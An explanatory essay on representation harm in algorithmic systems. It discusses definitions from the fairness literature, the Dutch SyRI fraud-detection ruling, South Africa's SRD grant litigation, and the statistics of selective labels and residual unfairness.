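# Representation harm in algorithmic systems: over- and under-representation of groups in data and development

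## What representation harm is

Representation harm occurs when developing or using an algorithmic system over- or under-represents certain groups of people. In one standard example, investigators looking for welfare fraud may scrutinise some racial groups far more than others. In another, a city that learns about potholes from a smartphone app may overlook neighbourhoods where many elderly people live. The concept is part of algorithmic fairness, the study of whether such systems discriminate by age, sex, ethnic origin, disability and similar characteristics. An algorithmic system can be a model that learns from data or a set of rules that a computer applies.

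### Where the definition comes from

The definition and both examples come from *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (Weerts, 2021), a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology. Weerts listed six types of harm and credited representation harm to Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), most of them at Microsoft. Their paper, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, described how they developed a fairness checklist for software teams through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

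Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* begins with five kinds of harm. AI systems can allocate things unfairly, serve some people worse than others, reinforce stereotypes, denigrate people, and over- or underrepresent groups, "or even treat them as if they don't exist". The checklist has little else on over- and underrepresentation, with no example of it and no argument for counting it as a harm.

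In the checklist by Madaio and colleagues, the AI system over- or underrepresents people. Weerts's definition in the lecture notes attributes this to "the development and usage" of the system, which includes what people do around a model, such as whom an agency gathers data about and whom it sends inspectors to visit. Madaio and colleagues had already included this idea in their procedure, which asks teams to look for over- and underrepresentation while they are still envisioning a system and again when they define its datasets, well before there is a model to test.

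Weerts's definition also drops the separate mention of people whom a system treats as non-existent. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package for measuring fairness, keeps this part under the name "erasure harms". One of its examples is a search engine that fails to mention Cahokia, an Indigenous site, to someone asking about historical places near St. Louis.

The 2021 wording is also slightly ambiguous, because "development and usage", read strictly, would require a skew in both. A later *List of Harms* on Weerts's website has "development or usage", which is surely the intended meaning. The list also adds the useful question of whether some groups carry more of the burden than others, even if they get nothing from the system. Its example is an Indigenous reservation whose residents, though not suspected of anything, underwent intense biomedical data collection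 without any significant improvement in their health.

### Representational harm and representation bias

Two other terms sound almost the same, and the literature does not keep them well apart.

Representational harm comes from how a system depicts or demeans a group, for example by stereotyping it. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished it from allocative harm in a 2017 paper. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes allocative harm as withholding opportunities or resources from people, and representational harm as stigmatising or stereotyping them. An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), gives the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records disproportionately often when someone searches for an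 African American name. If lenders then discriminate against loan applicants, that is allocative harm, but the stereotype does representational harm even if nobody loses a loan. Counting how many people from each group are in the data would not reveal this representational harm, because it lies in what the advertisements imply about a person.

The line between representation harm and representational harm is less clear than this example suggests. Wallach co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2020 checklist, and the checklist's preamble mentions harms that involve "the ways that AI systems represent the groups to which they belong". Over- and underrepresentation probably entered the list as a harm related to stereotyping. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, still counts both over-exposure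 and under-exposure of a group as representational harm, and treats erasure as the extreme case. Weerts and Shelby therefore use different names for much the same phenomenon. In practice, one can separate the two harms by examining the content of the depiction for representational harm and a group's share of the records, the checks or the repairs for representation harm.

Representation bias, by contrast, is a cause of harm, one of seven that Suresh and Guttag identify in machine learning. It occurs when the development sample (the data used to build a model) under-represents part of the population, and the model then works poorly for some of the people it will be used on. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them was markedly worse at recognising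 some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

Representation harm can come from measurement bias as well as representation bias. Of the two standard examples, only the pothole app is a case of representation bias, which concerns groups with too little data. In the welfare example, investigators visit some people constantly and so have too much data about them. Suresh and Guttag would class this as measurement bias, which includes watching one group more closely than another. Weerts does the same later in the lecture notes, illustrating measurement bias with a fraud analyst who overly scrutinises some groups.

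Skewed sampling has been considered a harm only fairly recently. According to Gizmodo, Crawford gave a keynote on bias at a machine learning conference in 2017 that contrasted the technical, statistical meaning of "bias", which included over- and under-representing populations, with the harm that systems do to people. Three years later, a list of harms included skewed sampling.

### Allocation harm and quality-of-service harm

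Two better-known harms can follow from representation harm. Allocation harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information, as when a program that screens job applications picks men more often than women. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system fails disproportionately for some people, as when speech recognition does not work for users whose disability affects how clearly they speak. According to Fairlearn, a product that works worse for one person than for another causes this harm even if no one loses a job or loan.

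In the pothole case, under-representation leads directly to allocation harm. If a city sends its repair crews where the reports are, a neighbourhood with few reports gets few repairs, whatever the state of its streets. The welfare case fits the definition of allocation harm less well, because most people would rather not be investigated. It becomes an ordinary allocation harm once money is involved, for instance if the agency holds back a payment while it investigates.

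On quality of service, Suresh and Guttag give two invented examples. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records, and it misses more of them in women. Suspecting that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, the researcher adds more, and the model improves. A colleague building a model to rate job applicants finds that it underrates women. Adding more women to the data doesn't help, because the model is learning from human ratings that were already skewed. Under-representation caused the first problem but had little to do with the second, so a model's poor performance for a group is, on its own, weak evidence that the group was under-represented in the data.

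### How a risk model is built

Welfare agencies that use algorithms to look for fraud often rely on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a case is to have some outcome. Officials use the score to choose whom to check. Suresh and Guttag describe the steps in building a model, using a loan-approval system as their example, and a fraud model is built in much the same way. Every step can change how heavily a group is represented.

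The team starts by choosing a target, the thing to predict. The data doesn't record fraud directly, so the team needs a stand-in, such as deliberate deceit proved by an investigator, any overpayment, or any form with a mistake on it. Each stand-in picks out different people. If every mistake counts, claimants who struggle with the language of the form will make up a larger share of the "fraud" cases than if only deceit counted. Weerts recounts a health care case documented by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which a system used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had been spent on African American patients, the system underestimated how much care they needed.

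Next the team collects cases. Ideally these would mirror the people the agency will score, but usually they are whatever is on file. If the file consists of past investigations, a group that investigators visited often will make up much of it. Other ways of collecting data leave people out. Suresh and Guttag note that older and poorer people are less likely to own a smartphone, so data from an app can under-represent them, and that medical records on a condition may cover only patients who seemed ill enough to screen. Data can also come from the wrong place or time. Records that represent Boston well may be a poor match for Indianapolis, or for Boston thirty years later.

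Each case then needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "fraud found". An investigator can supply one only for claimants whom someone decided to check, so these outcomes are called selective labels. They also depend on how hard the investigator looks. Suresh and Guttag describe factories where supervisors count workers' errors as a measure of quality. The site with the strictest monitoring records the most errors, and may be monitored even more as a result. Similarly, Weerts notes that an analyst who tests one group more for fraud will find more cases in it and take this as confirmation, and that nobody can recover the true fraud rate from those records alone.

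In training, a computer adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average across all cases, which favours large groups. In the loan example, 600 of the 1,000 people are used for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. A group that makes up 5% of the 1,000 would have 30 people in training and 15 in the test. One additional mistake among those 15 would change the group's measured error rate by almost seven percentage points, so the team would hardly know whether the model works for that group. The overall error rate would not reveal a problem either, because errors on 15 people barely affect a rate measured across 300.

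The model now gives everyone a score, and the agency investigates people who score above a threshold it sets. The choice of threshold can considerably change the make-up of the caseload, even though the scores stay the same. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 benefit recipients belong to a minority. A low threshold might flag 2,400 people, of whom 800 (a third) are from the minority. A higher threshold might flag 800 people, of whom 400 (half) are from the minority.

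Finally, the agency deploys the model. Caseworkers may take a high score more seriously for some people than for others, as Weerts suggests a judge might do with a black defendant, and the groups' shares change again. The caseworkers' findings go back into the files the team will use to train the next version. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's choices produce the data that shape its next choices.

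### Over- or under-represented compared with whom

A group is over- or under-represented only relative to a reference population, and people who argue about representation harm do not always have the same one in mind.

| | Members of the group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Benefit recipients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| People under investigation | 400 | 600 | 40% |

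The group makes up 40% of those under investigation, 20% of recipients and 10% of residents. It is therefore over-represented by a factor of four compared with residents and by a factor of two compared with recipients. Both figures are right. Members of the group are twice as common among recipients as among residents, which reflects who needs benefits, and twice as common again among the people the agency picks, which reflects the agency's choices. Someone who objects to how the agency selects its cases should therefore compare with recipients, while someone who objects that the state polices benefits harder than, say, tax returns has a reason to compare with residents, because that complaint is about the whole burden on the group.

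The investigation rate is the share of a group that is checked. In the same table, it is 20% for the group's recipients (400 of 2,000) and 7.5% for the others (600 of 8,000), so a recipient from the group is about 2.7 times as likely to be investigated. This is higher than the earlier ratio of two because it compares the group with everyone else, while the earlier ratio compared it with all recipients, including the group itself.

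Nobody knows the group's share of fraud, because the known cases come from the investigations in dispute. An agency might argue that the proper comparison is with people who commit fraud, but it cannot show that the group accounts for 40% of the fraud and therefore warrants 40% of the investigations.

The choice of reference population sometimes depends more on values than on evidence. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return women at that rate. Five per cent is accurate if the reference population is actual chief executives, but only a tenth of the accurate rate if it is a population that is half women. They leave the decision to the people affected and others with a stake in it, and I think they are right that it can't be made from the data.

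The choice of benchmark is easier for pothole reports. Suppose a district has 10% of a city's residents, 15% of its potholes and 5% of the reports. Its share of reports is half its share of residents and a third of its share of potholes. For planning repairs, the share of potholes is the better benchmark.

A dataset may serve a small group poorly even if it matches the reference population exactly. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5% are pregnant, as in the population. A model trained on it will probably be less reliable for pregnant people because it has fewer of them to learn from. A team might therefore over-represent a small group on purpose. Madaio and colleagues suggest considering this but warn against overburdening the group's members. Whether a large share of the data helps or harms a group depends on what being in the data leads to. Being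 left out can help, as when a household avoids a fraud investigation, or harm, as when a street's potholes go unreported and unrepaired.

The legal scholar Katyal (2026) pairs "underrepresentation and exclusion" with "oversurveillance" in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, before the checklist appeared. Katyal's example of underrepresentation is a beauty contest judged by AI, with 6,000 entrants from over a hundred countries. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, which the contest's chief science officer attributed mainly to training data with too few people of colour. The example of oversurveillance is a Chicago police list of some 400 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in violence. The algorithm's designer used records of earlier crimes and left out race and neighbourhood, but Katyal replies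 that the police watch some people more closely, so more of their offences are recorded. A police commander visited one man on the list, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit further crimes.

In both cases, Katyal is mainly concerned with the wrong predictions, extra suspicion and unequal treatment that skewed data lead to. Weerts goes further and holds that a lack of diversity can be unfair in itself, and that representation harm can occur before a system has predicted anything.

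## How the harm can arise before any prediction

Weerts gives no argument for the claim that this harm can arise before any prediction. If the claim is true, a system could pass most fairness tests after the harm has already happened. These tests compare a model's output across groups, for example how often it selects men and women or how often it makes mistakes about them, so nobody can run them until the model has produced output.

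Before a model can score anyone, people have to collect data and decide where to use the model and how someone gets into its files. Each of these steps can affect people, and this section looks at a case of each.

### Burden without benefit

Weerts's *List of Harms* uses an Indigenous reservation as an example of harm from data collection. Weerts credits the example to *Data and its (dis)contents*, a 2020 survey by Amandalynne Paullada and colleagues of how machine learning researchers develop and use datasets. The example is one sentence long and omits the reservation's name, who collected the data and what anyone built with them, so it is more useful for understanding what Weerts means by a burden than as evidence that one occurred.

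The harm to the residents must come from the data collection itself. Biomedical research can take up people's time, cause them discomfort and give strangers intimate information about them. This happens on the day of the test, whether or not anybody later trains a model. The lack of improvement in the residents' health cannot be the harm by itself, because if their health stayed as it would have been anyway, the collection left it no worse.

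The missing benefit raises a separate concern about fairness. Medical researchers often ask people to put up with inconvenience, and this is usually justified because those people, or others like them, may get better treatment. If the better treatment goes to others, this justification fails, and the community has done more than its share of the work. This concern depends on facts that the example doesn't include: how heavily researchers studied other communities, whether the residents agreed to take part, and who gained.

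Attributing a burden to an algorithmic system can also be difficult. Suppose doctors collect data to study a disease, and years later a machine learning researcher trains a model on it. The burden came before the prediction, but it was not part of developing an algorithmic system, because nobody was developing one at the time. Under Weerts's definition, it would count as representation harm only if the doctors collected the data for the system, or if the later use made things worse, for instance by using the data for a purpose the residents never agreed to. The same question arises for any model trained on existing records.

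### Choosing where to look for fraud

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government instrument for finding fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes by linking the files of different public bodies. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run a project. The project could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes, fines and civic integration, and the judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

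A processing agency replaced people's identities with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The model assigned points for each risk indicator, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, with more points for less probable indicators. Anyone who scored above a preset cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decoded these cases, removed false positives and decided whether to issue a risk report, which meant the person was worth investigating.

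In the Dutch SyRI projects, the authorities started by choosing a place. Between 2008 and 2014, anti-fraud teams used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects. They completed 21 of these, and in 19 they investigated addresses in a particular neighbourhood. After SyRI got its own legislation, the authorities launched five more projects. Four had a location in their names: the Afrikaander neighbourhood in Rotterdam, Bloemhof and Hillesluis in the same city, "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel, and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts. According to the minister, besides tackling fraud, neighbourhood projects served to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoid it.

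The investigation rate was therefore skewed before the risk model had scored anybody. A fraudster in a wealthy suburb had no chance of a SyRI risk report. The claimants, a coalition of civil society groups supported by a trade union federation and the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued that this was harmful in itself. They said that looking harder in a problem area turns up more irregularities there, which confirms the area's reputation and reflects badly on its residents, including those who are never the subject of a risk report. This argument is the part of the case closest to Weerts's claim.

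On 5 February 2020 the court ruled, on other grounds, that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and that it had no binding effect. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. Their main objection was secrecy. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour, so neither the people in the files nor the court could check how the system picked its cases. The judges also objected to the amount of data and the lack of independent review before a project began. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

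The Hague District Court held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate or unlawful. It saw a risk that the system would make biased links, for example based on a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background, but it could not judge whether the safeguards were good enough without seeing the model. Privacy First goes further than the court did, writing that SyRI "had discriminatory and stigmatizing effects". The court also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that European data protection law restricts, or whether the legislation breached the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

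One finding does bear on when harm begins. The Hague District Court held that a risk report has a significant effect on a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty follows. The minister could keep the report for up to two years, the police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed. This shows that someone can be affected before an official takes any decision about them. It doesn't quite show that they can be affected before a prediction, because a risk report comes out of the risk model. (The government denied that SyRI predicted anything and described it as a comparison of existing facts, which the court had no means of verifying.)

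The court came closer to addressing harm before any prediction when it considered people whose data SyRI processed without producing a report. The authorities had to destroy these data within four weeks of the analysis, but the judges held that the people concerned should still reasonably be able to find out what had happened to their data. Without a report, any intrusion on these people came from the gathering and processing of their data.

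### Who can apply for South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with an income of no more than R624 a month. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and since April 2022 people have had to apply online. A computer checks each applicant against government databases and bank records. Weerts's definition of an algorithmic system includes even fairly simple rules like these.

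The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. The judge, Twala (2025), found largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The government had argued that the online form was quick and easy, and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or, in rural areas, their chief. Twala considered the option of using a chief's phone irrelevant. Some eligible people live where the network is poor or cannot use a computer, and applicants for South Africa's other grants can get help from officials in person. The judge declared the online-only rule unconstitutional and added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to it.

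Twala also struck down both automated checks as unreasonable. All parties accepted that the databases, which cover matters such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, were out of date, so the system could turn someone away over a job or a bursary that had ended. The bank check counted all money that entered an account during the month as income, including loans and money the applicant was holding for a relative. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed, and applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence. Twala held that the state persisted with both checks to save money, but did not object to safeguards against fraud in themselves. Similarly, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), notes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

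The online-only rule supports Weerts's claim because it excludes people who cannot fill in the form before the system decides anything about them. The faulty checks do not support it, since they did their damage when the system made a decision. People who never reach the checks are also missing from any count of the system's mistakes. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the two organisations put the error rate of the databases at 33% at the appeal hearing. Even if that figure is right, it cannot include people who never managed to apply.

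Figures in the judgment suggest how many people can be lost at this stage. When new regulations took effect in April 2022, applications fell within a month from more than 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% both before and after, so nearly all of the fall in approvals corresponds to people who did not apply. Gaffley attributes the drop in successful applicants to the new digital process. But the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, which must have ruled out or discouraged many people, so nobody can tell from these totals how many the online form kept out.

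A later comparison has the same weakness. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were eligible for the grant, and it received 14 million applications in March 2023. If the estimate holds for that month, at least 4.3 million eligible people did not apply, though some of them may not have heard of the grant or wanted it. Twala agreed with the applicants in the case that most people poor enough to qualify have no smartphone and no access to a computer or the internet. If that is right, many of those who applied online probably borrowed a device or had help, as the government said they could. Lacking a device evidently did not always prevent people from applying, and the judgment does not estimate how many people were unable to apply.

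The ruling may be overturned. Twala (2025) granted the government leave to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reported that one judge asked why officials could not help "people without the means to even buy a cellphone" at the agency's offices. Another asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. Counsel for the government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes, and warned that manually handling a system with about 15 million people on it would bring "administrative paralysis". The Treasury estimated that the changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, but that range depends on how far the grant and the income threshold rise, and is little guide to the cost of taking applications at a counter. The court reserved judgment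 and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the government was holding back its plans for a permanent basic income until the court ruled.

### How much weight the cases can bear

The South African case comes close to showing that people can be excluded before any prediction is made, but no number of such cases would show how common the harm is. The public knows the details of SyRI and the relief grant largely because organisations with lawyers took the state to court. Agencies that chose their districts sensibly, or kept a counter open, gave nobody a reason to sue, so a collection of judgments will make problems look more frequent than they are. But people who are missing from a system's records are easy to overlook and badly placed to bring a case, which has the opposite effect.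 It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Judges also answer different questions from researchers. A court can strike down a rule because the state failed to justify it, without finding out how many people the rule affected, and both courts did roughly that. Neither court measured what would have happened otherwise. In-person service at an office also excludes people, such as those who live far away or cannot take a day off work. Estimating how often representation harm precedes prediction would require a sample of systems that were not chosen because they had gone wrong, and a count of the people affected by each system before its model ran.

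### Whether a skewed dataset is a harm or only a cause

Someone could accept the facts of these cases but object that Weerts misdescribes them, because a skewed dataset is only a cause of harm. While the hospital records with too few women in them sit unused on a server, nobody is worse off, and nobody will be if an engineer fills the gap before anyone trains a model. Weerts's *List of Harms* has separate columns for hazards and harms, and it places representation harm under harms. The objection is that skewed data belong under hazards.

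The objection relies on a particular idea of harm, which Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, trace to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, to harm people is to set back their interests, so that they end up worse off than they would have been without the activity in question. Diberardino and colleagues found that most articles on algorithmic harm never define the word, and that those which do usually rely on Feinberg. (Luke Stark, the third author, had also worked on the 2020 checklist.)

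The objection seems correct about the file on the server. But people often state it as the claim that nobody is worse off until someone makes a decision, which confuses the model's prediction with the decisions of the people around it. Harm may well require a decision, but it can arise without a prediction. In the cases above, people made important decisions before any model had run, such as testing the residents of a reservation, sending SyRI to Schalkwijk, and not taking applications at the counter.

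#### An investigation is a burden

An investigation or a programme of medical tests burdens people even if it leads to no further action. A benefit recipient who has to produce a year of bank statements and let an inspector into the house loses time and privacy, and a later apology restores neither. This loss clearly meets Feinberg's standard for harm. The same reasoning applies to people on the reservation, if the data collection there was as intense as Weerts reports, and to welfare recipients whom officials investigate because of where they live or who they are.

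It covers the residents of the SyRI districts less well, because most of them probably never noticed that the government had linked their files. The law required only a notice in the official gazette, not a letter to each household. The state still arguably set back their interest in privacy without their knowledge, which is close to what The Hague District Court held. Stigma is harder to classify as a harm because, according to Diberardino and colleagues, Feinberg counts unpleasant experiences such as hurts and offences as harms only when they impede an interest. The reputation of a problem district would count if, say, employers turned down applicants from Schalkwijk because of it. The claimants argued that SyRI reinforced a negative image of residents, but the court made no finding that this had caused anyone a loss.

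#### A missing record can mean neglect

Missing data can also harm people. The city in the pothole example can neglect a street without using a model if nobody there complains. Similarly, a person who can't apply for the relief grant gets nothing, because the agency pays only those who apply. This point applies to the potholes and the online-only rule, but not to the reservation or SyRI, where the complaint is about too much attention.

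The difficulty with this comparison is choosing the baseline. A person who cannot use the online form is no worse off than if there were no grant, but is R370 a month worse off than if the agency also took applications at its offices. Feinberg's test therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether "the activity" is the grant or the decision to run it online. Diberardino and colleagues mention rival accounts on which harm means putting someone in a bad state, whatever the alternative, but these do not help much here because the online form did not make anybody poor. In South Africa, the constitution supplies a baseline. It gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, within the state's available resources, and Twala measured the online-only rule against that right. A pothole app usually has no such baseline, so a resident would have to argue for one.

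#### People can suffer a wrong without a loss

The remaining reply is to stop calling the problem a harm but still object to it. Diberardino and colleagues stress that Feinberg separates harms from wrongs. Wronging people means treating them in an unjust and morally indefensible way, which does not always leave them worse off. They adapt an example in which a job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's algorithm rejects the application because the job seeker belongs to a protected group, while Company B makes an offer, which the job seeker gladly accepts. The job seeker would have turned down Company A anyway because they disliked it. Company A has wronged this person but has not necessarily harmed them.

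The example shows that a wrong doesn't require a harm, but it doesn't show that a wrong can precede a prediction, because Company A's algorithm has already run. A South African with an income of R700 a month and no means of applying online loses nothing under the online-only rule, because the income is above the threshold. But if the state owes everyone a fair chance to apply, it has wronged this person before any check takes place. The reply also applies to SyRI residents whose files the government linked, found uninteresting and destroyed. Weerts's remark that a lack of diversity can violate fairness by itself also makes better sense as a claim about wrongs, because it doesn't depend on anyone having lost something.

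This argument can be taken too far. Diberardino and colleagues return to the health care system that underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and hold that it also wronged the white patients, although they received extra care as a result. If a biased system wrongs everyone in it, saying that it wrongs people no longer identifies the group with the grievance. Not every skew is unjust, either. A collection of holiday photographs with few elderly people wrongs nobody unless its makers owed them a place. And Feinberg himself thought that few wrongs are entirely harmless, so cases like that of the person with R700 may be rare compared with those of people who miss out on money they qualify for.

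The choice between "harm" and "wrong" also affects what a developer or an agency ought to do. Diberardino and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid every harm, because any system favours some interests over others. They argue that designers should try to keep harms small, but should not build a system that one can reasonably expect to wrong people. Counsel for the South African Treasury used the language of harm when he told the appeal judges that in a system with millions of applications "some compromises have to be made". If the online-only rule merely harms some applicants, this is a fair point, and it matters how many there are and what it would cost to help them. If the state owes them another way to apply, as Twala held, their number matters much less.

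## The mathematics of skewed records

A record of fraud or of a pothole exists only if the thing happened and somebody detected or reported it. On average, therefore,

recorded cases = true cases × probability of detection or reporting.

If one group has more recorded cases than another, it may have more true cases, a higher chance of detection, or both, and the number of records does not show which. (The identity leaves out false records, such as an honest mistake that an investigator logs as fraud.)

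### Two ways to label the same files

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to two groups of 10,000 people, A and B, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The agency checks a random 10% of A and a random 30% of B, and a check always uncovers fraud if there is any. It finds 50 cases in A and 150 in B.

What a model learns from these records depends on how its developers treat the people nobody checked. If the developers count unchecked people as honest and train on all 20,000 people, the model learns that 0.5% of A and 1.5% of B commit fraud, so B looks three times as risky. If they train only on checked people, the model learns the correct rate of 5% for both groups.

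Training on checked people works here only because the agency chose them at random. Suppose instead that it checks members of A only after a strong tip-off. It makes 500 such checks and finds fraud in 20%, while it still finds fraud in 5% of its random checks in B.

| | Fraud found in A | Fraud found in B | Model trained on everyone | Model trained on checked people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks in both groups | 50 in 1,000 checks | 150 in 3,000 checks | B three times as risky | Equal risk |
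| Tip-offs in A, random checks in B | 100 in 500 checks | 150 in 3,000 checks | B 1.5 times as risky | A four times as risky |

The two groups are equally honest. With tip-offs in A, the agency checks six times as many people in B, so a model trained on everyone rates B as riskier, while a model trained only on checked people rates it as safer. Over-checking a group can therefore raise or lower its apparent risk, depending on how the developers make the labels. The fraud analyst in Weerts's lecture notes tests one group more, counts the cases, and takes the extra ones as confirmation. Dividing the cases by the number of checks would avoid this mistake but could lead to the opposite one.

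### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant would fail to return if the judge releases the defendant. A closely related problem in medicine has a much older name. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers have long studied "verification bias", which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients have the definitive examination.

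Chen, Li and Mao (2023) formalize the problem in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. A developer wants a model that makes few mistakes across the whole population but can count mistakes only among people with labels. As the dataset grows, the measured error rate converges to the rate among labeled people, which generally differs from the rate across the whole population, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

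A developer could correct for this under three conditions. Among people who look the same to the caseworker, those who get a check must be no more likely to commit fraud than those who do not. Everyone must have had some chance of a check, a condition known as overlap. The developer must also see what the caseworker saw. If the agency's files don't mention the tip-offs, the developer can't tell from them why checks in A succeed so often. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that existing computer science methods for selective labels rule out this problem by assuming that past decisions depended only on recorded information.

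Recording the tip-offs would help, but the agency still never checked anyone in A without one, so overlap fails. It failed in SyRI too, for everyone outside the chosen districts. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people whom every official would readily dismiss never get a label. They suggest using the officials' agreement as a substitute. In the welfare case, this would mean labelling people as honest if no caseworker would check them. Training a model on everyone relies on the same assumption, but this method applies it only where caseworkers agree. It still goes wrong if they all overlook the same thing.

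#### Using differences between officials

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses the fact that some officials are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so each judge sees a similar mix. One judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known, and remove the 10 whom the model rates riskiest. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. This avoids having to guess what the defendants in custody would have done. But contraction can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's, and it evaluates a finished model without showing how to train a better one.

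Chen and colleagues use the same differences for training. For example, suppose two caseworkers are assigned claimants at random. One checks 10% of her claimants and finds fraud in 2% of all those assigned to her, while the other checks 30% and finds fraud in 3%. Checking another 20% of claimants therefore uncovered fraud in another 1%, which is a fraud rate of 5% among the extra people checked. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation gives the true rate for everyone if and only if the unrecorded things that make caseworkers disagree about a claimant are uncorrelated with fraud.

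They consider this assumption too strong for many purposes and derive bounds that don't require it. In the example, the busier caseworker left 70% of claimants unchecked, and any number of them could be committing fraud, so the true rate is between 3% and 73%. The approach also requires caseworkers to be equally good at finding fraud. If the one who checks more people also searches harder, the comparison can't separate the effect of checking more people from the effect of searching harder.

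*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much accuracy a decision-maker must give up to treat groups more equally. The data determine this trade-off exactly if past officials used only recorded information and everyone had a chance of selection. If officials acted on unrecorded information, the data give only a range. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing how often a system selects members of each group requires no labels. An agency can therefore compare investigation rates relatively safely, since it knows whom it checked. Comparing how often a model is wrong about each group requires labels for people nobody checked. The paper studies filling in these labels with another model's predictions, but any skew in those predictions can then carry over into the measure of fairness.

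### Residual unfairness

Developers who know their data are skewed might adjust the model, rather than the data, until it treats the groups equally. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that this can leave much of the original unfairness in place, because developers can verify equal treatment only among people who have labels in the data.

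Equal opportunity, a common standard, requires the model in the welfare case to wrongly flag the same share of honest people in each group. Developers can meet it by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose they accept wrongly flagging 10% of honest people. Among the honest people in B whom the agency checked at random, 10% have a risk score above 40, so the threshold for B is 40. In A, the agency checked only people who looked suspicious, so the honest people it checked have much higher scores. Of these, 10% score above 80, so the threshold for A is 80.

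The agency then runs the model on everyone. In B it flags 10% of honest people, as planned. But few honest people in A look as suspicious as the ones the agency checked before, so perhaps only 1% of all honest people in A score above 80. An honest member of B is therefore ten times as likely to face an investigation as an honest member of A, although the model passed its fairness test.

The general calculation takes the share of honest people the model flags among those with labels and subtracts the share it flags in the whole population, separately for each group. The result is 9 percentage points for A and zero for B. The residual unfairness is the difference between these two results, 9 points.

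Kallus and Zhou then prove that the adjusted model will disadvantage B again if officials used to give A more "benefit of the doubt", checking only those in A who looked very suspicious while checking B on weaker grounds. Their simplest theorem requires the honest people checked in B to look less suspicious than B's honest members in general, which would happen only if investigators were very bad at choosing whom to check. A weaker version, which they consider more realistic, allows checked people to look more suspicious than average in both groups, provided the difference is larger in A across the range of thresholds in use.

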